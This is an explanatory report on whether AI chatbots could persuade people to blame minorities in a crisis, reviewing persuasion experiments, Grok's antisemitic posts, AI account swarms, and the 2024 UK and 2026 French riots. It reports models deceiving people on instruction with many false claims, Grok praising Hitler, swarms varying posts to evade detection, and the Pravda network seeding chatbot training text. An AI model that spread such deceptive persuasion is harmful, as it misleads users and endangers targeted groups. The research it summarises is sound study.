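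## How well can AI systems persuade people of a false culprit?

A chatbot can ask each person what they believe, answer their objections and supply more evidence within seconds, whereas a radio station gives all its listeners the same message. Researchers have recently run large experiments on how much such conversations change people's minds, mostly about politics and conspiracy theories.

Experiments in which an AI blames an ethnic or religious group for a misfortune are hard to find. Few researchers would want to spread a scapegoating narrative, even briefly, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects.

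### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then exchange text messages for about ten minutes with an AI system told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. The AI is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Most experiments also have a control group that chats with an AI about something unrelated, because ratings can drift even without an argument.

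Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who heard the argument, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The effect is then

(62 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 10 points.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 points while the others stayed put. It does not mean that 10 percent of people changed their minds. The second possibility is more worrying because even a small mob can persecute people.

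### Political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Across the experiments, models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims.

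How developers trained a model mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model predicted a gain of only 1.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second AI to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o, so a persuasive AI does not have to be expensive.

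Giving the models personal information, which they could use to tailor their arguments, added only 0.4 points in these experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages. The British experiments were much larger, and in them a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. A benefit from conversation is therefore fairly likely, while a large benefit from tailoring is rather unlikely.

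The most persuasive models were among the least accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

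Lying does not seem to have made these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one of them to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, offers an explanation for the false claims. If a model has to keep producing facts, he says, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones".

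Opinions about well-known politicians were harder to change. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people chat with an AI that supported one of the candidates in a coming election. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters just over 2 points towards Trump. The researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025, and people there moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had opposed. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland said they had changed how they planned to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

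*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

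Even after the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a debater, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's main advantage was apparently that it could produce many claims quickly. Readers were also poor at noticing errors, as whether they felt a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

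### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Conspiracy theories are closer to scapegoating narratives than positions on most political issues are, because they typically blame an event on people who did not cause it, whereas neither side of most political issues is simply wrong.

In an encouraging early study from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. According to *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), belief fell by 19.4 percent after three rounds of conversation, compared with 2.9 percent in the control group. Even people who considered the theory central to their worldview became less sure of it.

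In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the same method on 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Belief fell by 13.1 points compared with the control group, close to the 12.3 and 16.8 points in the two 2024 experiments, even though these theories are centuries old and bound up with religion and identity. The AI was somewhat less effective with the most antisemitic participants.

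In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

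The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version misled people just as readily and raised belief almost as much, by 11.9 points. It lowered belief by 12.9 points. The experiment had no control group, but this is a minor weakness because people who chatted about something else in earlier experiments hardly changed their minds.

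These averages hide the fact that large shifts away from a theory were more common than large shifts towards one. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while only 7 percent of those who heard the case for one moved that far towards it. GPT-4o was therefore better at making people suspicious than at making them certain, though it sometimes did both. One person who was 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour was 99 percent sure after the conversation.

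Three newer models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had:

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

A fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually ignored the instruction to mislead people and argued against the theory instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people the model was supposed to convince. The models differed mostly in how often they followed the instruction, so whether an AI will help someone spread a false story depends heavily on its developer.

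Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models in the table and raised belief the most, which suggests that inventing more evidence did not make a model more persuasive, though three models are too few to be sure. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theory, but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against it. The rise was small partly because, in about 15 percent of the conversations, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only about two-thirds as effective as before.

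Being able to lie therefore helped an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, although it had made no difference on political issues. This is plausible because people can find plenty of true evidence for either side of an argument about taxes, while there is less true evidence for a false accusation. But true statements can also mislead. Nazi propagandists could have led people to blame Jews for the banking crisis by stating only facts about Danatbank's Jewish manager and the bank's bad loans.

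People also seemed to like the AI more when it misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and gained more trust in AI when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. They had all chosen a theory they half believed, so they may simply have found it more pleasant to talk to an AI that agreed with it.

### Correction and fading

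As soon as the misled participants had given their second rating, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI might have used false information, and had them talk to another AI that rebutted the first one's claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. The participant who had been 99 percent sure about the chemicals went down to 10 percent.

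So people could give up their new beliefs, at least within minutes and with a patient tutor. Outside an experiment, the source of a false accusation seldom confesses and then arranges a rebuttal. The corrections also mean that we don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI changed political opinions or argued against a conspiracy theory:

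| Experiment | Time until follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy theories | 2 months | All of it |
| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 to 6 weeks | About half |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British political issues | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Lin and colleagues, American voters | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI compared with human experts | 5 to 10 months | About a seventh |

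In the last of these, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Effects lasted longer in the conspiracy experiments, but there the AI was correcting people. A false belief might fade faster as people came across contrary evidence, or more slowly if their neighbours kept repeating it. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain such a belief.

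The effect of AI persuasion fades over time, but this offers limited protection in a panic, when violence can come quickly. Nearly all the pogroms that followed the October Manifesto of 1905 happened within about a month, and a third or more of the persuasive effect might still remain after that long.

### Beliefs about a group

A person can believe that a secret group caused a disaster without becoming hostile to an ethnic or religious minority. The experiment by Jeboda and colleagues comes closest to having an AI encourage such hostility. They had 658 White Americans without Latin American backgrounds talk to GPT-4o. For some, it described immigrants from Latin America as fellow Americans, either with or without a Latin American identity as well. For others, it stressed that these immigrants were culturally separate and incompatible, because the researchers wanted to know whether AI could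 deepen divisions.

The inclusive conversations made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, but had no clear direct effect on helping behaviour or on beliefs about the value of diversity. People who adopted more of the AI's language about separateness were less willing to help immigrants, although they may have been less willing to begin with. Calling a group culturally different is also much milder than blaming it for a disaster.

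Attitudes to a group may be harder to change than beliefs about what it has done. In the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, people became much less sure of the theory, but their average opinion of Jews hardly changed. Only the 266 participants who had disliked Jews at the start became clearly more favourable towards them, by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In its British experiment, people who played a refugee in a conversation with an AI became 9.7 points more willing to support refugees. In Kenya, which hosts far more refugees, the increase was 12.6 points. Factual corrections made no clear difference in Britain but raised support by 6.9 points in Kenya.

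The study could easily have missed a modest change in how people saw refugees. In Britain, a conversation designed to encourage empathy improved perceptions by 4.1 points and support by 3.6 points, but only the change in support was statistically significant, because perceptions were measured much less precisely. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that general perceptions of refugees, such as whether they are a threat, stayed the same.

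All these conversations were meant to make people kinder, and it may be easier or harder to make them crueller. Rabb and colleagues mention a British experiment, with only 57 people, in which a false story that Jews had stayed away from work on 11 September 2001 increased prejudice against Jews. In Hattersley and colleagues' Bimboola experiment, one short article raised belief in a conspiracy theory about immigrants. Neither experiment used a chatbot, so such accusations can be made more believable without AI, but these studies don't show whether an AI would do it better.

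### Would it work outside a survey?

The participants in these experiments agreed to talk to an AI, and most were paid to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this may be the most important limit on their findings, because few people outside a study would choose to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a machine.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a chatbot could convert a whole country, but people can come across a political argument without seeking one out. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In *Science News*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested a more realistic version, in which an AI with a hidden motive gave people everyday advice. Their beliefs shifted by about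 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction, so it does not show how well the AI steered them.

An AI can also write messages that people read without talking to it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that such messages changed attitudes in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on divisive subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. Written messages are less persuasive than conversations in the British data, but they are much easier to show to people.

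Paid participants may also be more attentive than other people, or more likely to give the answers they think researchers want. The second concern is easier to answer. Rabb and colleagues told some participants that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving any evidence against it. This made the desired answer obvious, yet belief fell by only about 4 points compared with the control group, while the full conversation reduced it by 13. A wish to please researchers is also unlikely to explain an effect that is still detectable after five to ten months.

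We know less about how people who would never join such a study would respond. In the comparison with human experts, the AI had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend much on age or politics, but it doesn't show whether the AI would have the same advantage with people unwilling to take part. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

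Distrust of the source also makes people harder to persuade. In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. But *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that the country Americans thought an AI came from made no difference to how much it persuaded them, so a hostile government might not have to hide its chatbot's nationality.

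Established opinions are another obstacle. Americans had heard about Donald Trump for years by 2024, and a six-minute conversation moved them by only a few points. Most people have also long held opinions about well-known minorities, but a scapegoating narrative does not have to change those first. It can start with a new event whose causes nobody yet understands, such as a bank failure or a disease outbreak. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments were unsure at the start and moved much further than the American voters did. Costello and colleagues' results may therefore be a better guide to the first days of a crisis, though none of these experiments took place in one.

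For scapegoating, the most important objection is that people can believe something without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues did find an effect on behaviour in 2026. They gave people £1 and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers repeated the offer some months later, neither group still gave clearly more than the control group. Donating a few pence to a popular charity is also a smaller and more respectable act than attacking a neighbour.

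People were also more careful about supporting a theory in public than about believing it in private. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by only about 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from no change. The two kinds of conversation changed private belief by similar amounts.

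The researchers think people hesitate to post something that might be false because doing so could damage their reputation. That hesitation would slow the spread of an accusation even if an AI had convinced many people privately. Bursztyn and colleagues found that a crisis can make hostility to immigrants look less like prejudice, so this safeguard may be weaker in a crisis.

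## How could AI persuasion exploit a crisis, and which steps have evidence?

Even if an AI changes someone's mind in a ten-minute conversation, persecution follows only if a shock occurs, a story ties the shock to a local grievance, many voices repeat the story, people feel free to express their hostility, and some of them act. AI could make each of these steps easier or faster, but it can't make a step much more likely if that step already happens in nearly every crisis.

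### Who or what would spread the story?

A government or political movement could deliberately use AI to exploit a crisis. Operation Overload, a covert Russian network active since 2023, posts videos that imitate Western news reports. According to The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think-tank, reported that the network clones experts' voices with AI and moves from country to country to exploit crises.

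Other people only want attention, because it earns advertising money. They don't have to hate anyone, or even care whether readers believe them. After a 17-year-old boy murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the killer alongside genuine police statements. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), investigators thought it "likely" that Google's advertising business had helped the site make money from the story. Google said it cut the site off two days later.

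A chatbot could reinforce a scapegoating story without anyone running a campaign. Someone who already suspects that migrants are behind the rising rents in his town might ask a chatbot, and it might agree. Nobody else would see the conversation. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated an AI's arguments more highly when it supported a conspiracy theory they half believed. The researchers had told the AI to support the theory, so the experiments don't measure how often chatbots agree unprompted. Asking a chatbot could also protect people in a crisis, since GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories even when the researchers told it to promote them.

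Propagandists may also try to reach people through chatbots that other companies run. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant for the software that collects training text for language models. If this works, a chatbot could repeat an accusation that neither its developer nor its user wanted to spread.

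Finally, a developer's own model can voice prejudice in public, as Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, did in July 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that Grok also criticised Hollywood's "Jewish executives".

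The posts peaked on 8 July, and xAI apologised later that week, blaming "deprecated code" in a recent update (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). According to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*, the update ran for 16 hours and caused Grok to copy and amplify users' extremist posts instead of filtering them out.

xAI said the underlying model was not at fault, which is only half convincing. An instruction can bring out only what a model is already able to write, and Costello and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how often they followed instructions to mislead people. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and source material probably contributed.

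Grok's posts show that a widely used chatbot can start spreading antisemitism without anyone planning a campaign. They are better evidence of prejudice than of scapegoating, because insulting Jews is not the same as blaming them for a particular misfortune. We also can't tell from the posts whether any readers became more hostile.

### From the shock to the attack

AI persuasion can convince people of a shock that never happened. During riots in France in October 2026, Operation Overload spread videos falsely claiming that migrants had raped protesters and that terrorist attacks were imminent. Rumours could do this long before AI. In 1348, the well-poisoning story reached some towns before the plague did. AI adds apparent proof, such as a realistic picture of the victims. There is good evidence that people make and share such fakes, but less evidence that viewers believe them.

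Someone then has to connect the shock to a local grievance. A language model can write such a story in seconds, in many languages and in as many versions as anyone wants. Witnesses told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a system for tailoring false messages to different audiences could cost as little as $400 to build. But false stories were never scarce, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive. AI clearly makes this step cheaper, which probably matters most in languages with few speakers and in places that propagandists used to ignore, and rather little where people already invent stories for free.

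AI could make a bigger difference by increasing the number of voices that repeat the story. Schroeder and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep separate identities, remember earlier conversations, adapt to people's reactions and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Platforms could often catch older networks of fake accounts because the accounts behaved too much alike. A swarm can vary what each account writes and when, so its accounts look more like strangers who happen to agree.

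A crowd of accounts run by one operator is persuasive because agreement between independent sources is normally good evidence. Suppose the odds that a rumour is true are 1 to 100, and that people are twice as likely to repeat it if it is true. Hearing it from ten independent people should multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the rumour about 91 percent likely. If one operator controls all ten accounts, they count as a single source, so the odds only double and the rumour is about 2 percent likely. Real people are not this exact, and they know that others repeat rumours without checking, but anyone who mistakes one source for ten will be far too confident.

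Schroeder and colleagues argue mostly from what AI systems are able to do. The real campaign they discuss was run on Twitter in 2016 by human staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits of a human workforce, which is true, but an AI campaign would still have to reach beyond a small group of heavy users. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, concludes that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". The effect of fake agreement on this scale is therefore plausible but largely untested.

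People have already used AI to fake protest crowds in videos and images. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) describes many such videos on TikTok. The protests never took place, and several of the German videos carried messages favouring the far-right party AfD, according to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*. In the same month, Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) identified AI-generated images of a protest in England about migrants.

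Videos like these could make hostility easier to express even if they accuse nobody. Bradley and colleagues found that hate crime in Britain rose after two votes revealed how many people disliked immigration, and a convincing fake crowd might have a similar effect. But a referendum result is much more credible than a TikTok video. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people whom an AI had persuaded of a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post about it. A famous politician who repeats an accusation probably does more to make it respectable than any number of anonymous accounts. The evidence about AI's role in this step is indirect and mixed.

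Of the steps, getting people to act has the least evidence. Radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Germany probably contributed to violence, but most of the Rwandan perpetrators Straus interviewed said that someone had recruited them in person, which a chatbot cannot do. A chatbot might encourage a man who is already thinking about attacking his neighbours. The experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about this, since the behaviour they measured was giving a few pence to charity.

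### Would AI be more dangerous in hard times?

Suppose AI-made stories blaming a minority do lead to some attacks. It does not follow that they lead to more attacks in a crisis. The regression for hardship and turmoil can be adapted to test this:

y = a + bH + cA + d(H×A)

Here y is the number of attacks per 1,000 towns per year, H is 1 in hard times and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if AI-made stories are circulating widely in the town and 0 otherwise. In these invented figures, hardship alone doubles attacks from 10 to 20, and AI alone raises them from 10 to 15. The three right-hand columns show what might happen in towns with AI-made stories:

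| | Without AI stories | With AI, if effects add | With AI, if effects multiply | With AI, if effects overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Hard times | 20 | 25 | 30 | 21 |
| Interaction effect (d) | | 0 | 5 | −4 |

If the effects of AI and a crisis add, AI causes 5 extra attacks in normal times and 5 in hard times, so a crisis makes AI no more dangerous than usual. If they multiply, AI raises attacks by half in both periods, which means 5 extra attacks in normal times and 10 in hard times. The effects could also overlap, with AI adding only 1 attack in a crisis because most people it reaches may have already heard the accusation from politicians and neighbours.

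Only the multiplying case supports the fear that AI persuasion is especially dangerous in hard times. Even then, most of the damage could happen in ordinary years. If one year in ten is hard and the stories circulate constantly, AI would cause 45 extra attacks per 1,000 towns over the nine ordinary years and 10 in the hard year.

Researchers with the same data could disagree about whether there is an interaction. In the multiplying case, a regression on the number of attacks would find one, but a regression on the logarithm of attacks would not, because it measures percentage changes and AI adds 50 percent in both periods. Both analyses would be correct, but anyone deciding how many police to send needs to know the number of attacks.

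Estimating d would also take a lot of data because attacks are so rare. At the rates in the table, researchers would need more than 20,000 yearly observations of towns in each of the four conditions to have a good chance of distinguishing the multiplying case from the adding one. That figure optimistically assumes that towns are independent.

The existing studies estimate other parts of the equation. Hackenburg and colleagues and Costello and colleagues measured something like c, but for beliefs rather than attacks, and did not vary hardship. Grosfeld and colleagues estimated an interaction between hardship and turmoil in the Russian Empire. Hattersley and colleagues' Bimboola experiment comes closest to estimating d, but the poverty was imaginary and the accusation came from an ordinary article, not an AI. None of these studies tested whether AI is more persuasive to people in hardship.

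Beliefs would be much easier to study than attacks. Researchers could repeat Costello and colleagues' experiment with people who had just lost their jobs and similar people who had not, and correct the false claims afterwards. This would show whether hardship makes people easier to convince, though it would not measure violence.

### The UK riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana attacked a dance class in Southport, murdering three girls and injuring ten other people. Within hours, people online were giving the killer the false name "Ali Al-Shakati" and claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. A riot broke out in Southport the next day, and others followed across the country, many of them targeting mosques and migrants. Police made more than 1,500 arrests, according to Police Professional's *Quick fixes not enough to address policing lessons of summer 2024 disorder* (2025).

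The story was scapegoating regardless of who the killer was, because it blamed other Muslims and asylum seekers for a crime they had not committed. The riots are a good test of whether a modern panic needs AI, but not of whether hardship makes AI more dangerous, because they followed a crime rather than an economic shock.

The parliamentary inquiry contains much less evidence that AI played a leading role in the Southport riots than suggested by the title of LSE's short explanatory video, *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025). The inquiry discusses two images on Meta's platforms that were probably AI-generated, one of a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men and the other of Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler. Meta's Oversight Board described the posts as supporting the riots, so they presumably appeared after the violence had begun.

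Channel3Now may also have used AI. One analyst thought the site was probably using it to collect text from social media and news reports, which would explain why the article included a false name next to genuine police statements. The article helped spread the name, and within an hour 270 accounts on X had mentioned it. But a person could have written the same article in a few minutes.

Two other things seem to have mattered more. On 30 July the police said the name was wrong, but the law restricted what else they could reveal about the suspect. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee later said such limits had "created an information vacuum that allowed disinformation to flourish" (quoted in The Independent, 2025).

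The platforms also promoted the false name, X in its trending topics and TikTok in its suggested searches. False or unfounded claims about the killer received 155 million impressions on X in twelve days, although one person can account for many impressions. Recommendation software is AI in the broad sense, but here it mostly spread stories that people had made up.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity played a key part in driving the violence. That is plausible given how quickly the riots followed the rumour. But the committee relied mainly on testimony and did not compare places where many people saw the posts with places where few did. One witness, from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, objected to blaming X for carrying messages and asked "would we blame the pigeons?" That comparison understates X's role, because X also selects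 the messages most likely to get a reaction.

Fake accounts may also have helped spread the misinformation. The head of counter-terrorism policing said that foreign bots had "turbo-charged" it, but the committee treated a foreign operation only as a possibility. The riots would very probably have happened without any AI-generated material, because the murders, the false name and the lack of official information would all have been the same.

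### The French riots of 2026

The French riots of October 2026 began as protests against living costs and declining public services, and turned into some of the worst violence the country had seen for decades. Foreign politicians and others then blamed the violence on immigration and radical Islam. President Macron called such claims "stupid", according to ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

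AI-generated pictures soon appeared, including one of an elderly couple stripped to their underwear, supposedly after a robbery during the unrest (Theodosiou, 2026, *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*). One post about the alleged attack had more than 3 million views by 19 October, although the Paris prosecutor's office had no information to support it (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest*). *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* (Lee and Summers) found that some of the footage was AI-generated and some was old and unrelated to the riots.

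The French foreign ministry counted how many people viewed posts about the riots on X from 16 to 18 October. According to The Straits Times, it looked at the ten most-viewed posts from each of several groups:

| Source of the posts | Views of the top ten posts |
|---|---|
| Officials, media and influencers linked to Donald Trump's MAGA movement | More than 49 million |
| Israeli officials, media and influencers | More than 35 million |
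| Pro-Russian accounts | 2.8 million |

The MAGA-linked and Israeli posts together had about thirty times as many views as the pro-Russian ones. A separate EU assessment found no evidence that Russia or anyone else had started or escalated the protests. Reuters saw both documents but could not verify their contents. The figures would also miss a swarm, which would spread its message across thousands of small posts that never reach a top ten.

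Even so, covert AI campaigns were probably not the main way the accusation spread. Well-known people made it openly, and the riots had started for other reasons. The AI-generated pictures vividly illustrated a story that was already popular. View counts don't show whether the pictures made anyone more hostile to migrants, or whether people struggling with high prices were more likely to believe them.

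The fakes also made it easier to dismiss real evidence. Macron complained of AI images showing scenes that had never happened (Boero, 2026, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*). Some of the violence was real, but he did not say which images he meant (Popular AI, 2026, *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*). The same doubt could hurt a minority under attack if people assume its videos of the attackers are fake.

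### Could AI cause the hardship itself?

AI could also help cause a crisis by putting large numbers of people out of work. In a 2024 British survey cited in *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), more than 70 percent of respondents were concerned about unemployment caused by AI. But worrying about unemployment is different from losing a job, and neither necessarily leads people to blame immigrants.

The evidence on economic worries and attitudes to immigrants is mixed. *Network Analysis of Attitudes towards Immigrants in Asia* (2020) cites research by Citrin and colleagues in which people's own finances only weakly predicted their attitudes, while pessimism about the country was a stronger predictor. The American survey that followed the same people from 2007 to 2020 found that people became more opposed to unauthorised immigration after losing a job. Surveys that follow the same people over time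 usually provide better evidence of cause and effect. But if Citrin and colleagues are right about pessimism, fear of AI could increase hostility even among people who keep their jobs.

Job losses from Chinese imports are a partial precedent for job losses from AI. Jones and colleagues found that anti-Black animus grew where white workers lost more than Black workers nearby, so the danger from AI may depend on how losses are split between groups as well as on the total number of jobs lost. But AI can do a lot of office work, so it may displace people who are better educated and better paid than the factory workers who lost their jobs to imports, and these people might react differently.

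A worker whose employer replaces him with software knows why he lost his job. He may blame his employer or the company that built the software, but that blame would have some basis, so it would not be scapegoating. Under Glick's theory, he should also be harder to convince that immigrants are responsible, because the cause is visible. Blame could shift to immigrants more easily when firms quietly stop hiring. A graduate who gets no reply to a hundred applications cannot tell whether the reason is AI, a weak economy or competition from other applicants, and a story about foreigners taking the jobs is already circulating.

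Mass unemployment caused by AI would also make it harder to measure how hardship changes the effect of AI persuasion. The places that adopted AI fastest might lose the most jobs, and their residents might also spend the most time talking to chatbots. Researchers would then have few places to study where hardship was high and chatbot use was low, or the reverse.

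## Can dangerous periods be recognised in time?

An official trying to foresee the first wave of Russian pogroms in the spring of 1881 would have had some of the information needed. It was public knowledge that revolutionaries had killed the tsar, and the government knew where it had sent emergency grain. But temperature records alone would not have shown the crop failure.

The historical evidence suggests five things to watch for, and some are much easier to see in time than others:

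| Condition | Visible within days | Visible within months | Often clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | A bank failure or a jump in food prices | A poor harvest or rising unemployment | Who could not repay their debts |
| Political turmoil | An assassination or a coup | Falling trust in the government | How long the turmoil would last |
| A visible target | Where known minorities live | Where newcomers have settled | Which group people would blame |
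| Weak protection | Troops leaving a town | Courts losing their independence | Whether the police would defend the victims |
| Circulating accusations | Public posts and broadcasts | Opinions in surveys | What people said in private |

Turmoil around an election allows more time to prepare than turmoil after an assassination, because elections are scheduled. *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025 2026 Technical Report* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) describes forecasts of election violence that extend two calendar years beyond the latest data.

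Economic signs are easy to misread. In mid-2026, bans on cereal exports kept food unusually cheap across much of West Africa, according to the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET, 2026). Low prices cut farmers' incomes, so a warning system triggered only by rising prices would not detect their losses.

How well a targeted group is protected is even harder to judge. In 1905, pogroms increased more in Russian settlements with a police office than in those without one, so a warning system that treated police offices as a sign of protection would have misjudged the danger.

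### Spotting accusations

Public accusations can now be visible almost at once. For example, a false name for the Southport killer was spreading on X before the first riot began. Language models can already sort large amounts of text by who blames whom, as in Hunter and Shin's project on tweets by members of Congress.

A program that tracks accusations would first have to recognise them, which is hard because they are rare. Suppose one post in 10,000 blames a minority for a disaster, and the program catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of harmless posts. In a million posts, it would find 90 of the 100 accusations and flag about 10,000 harmless posts. Even if accusations became a hundred times as common, the total number of flags would not quite double.

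The second test is whether a rise in accusations predicts violence. To find out, researchers would need records of rumours that led to no violence as well as those that ended in riots. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings, leaves "dangerous speech" out of its model because it has no suitable data covering nearly all countries over several decades.

The program might also report widespread anger where there was none if one operator ran a thousand fake accounts. It would miss an accusation that spread through private conversations, including conversations with a chatbot.

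### What existing systems can forecast

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which ranks 168 countries by their risk of a new mass killing within two years. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because those civilians belong to a particular group. Its model uses more than 30 facts about each country to identify those that resemble countries where mass killings began in the past. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* lists these facts, which include population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts, economic growth and the share of people who face discrimination.

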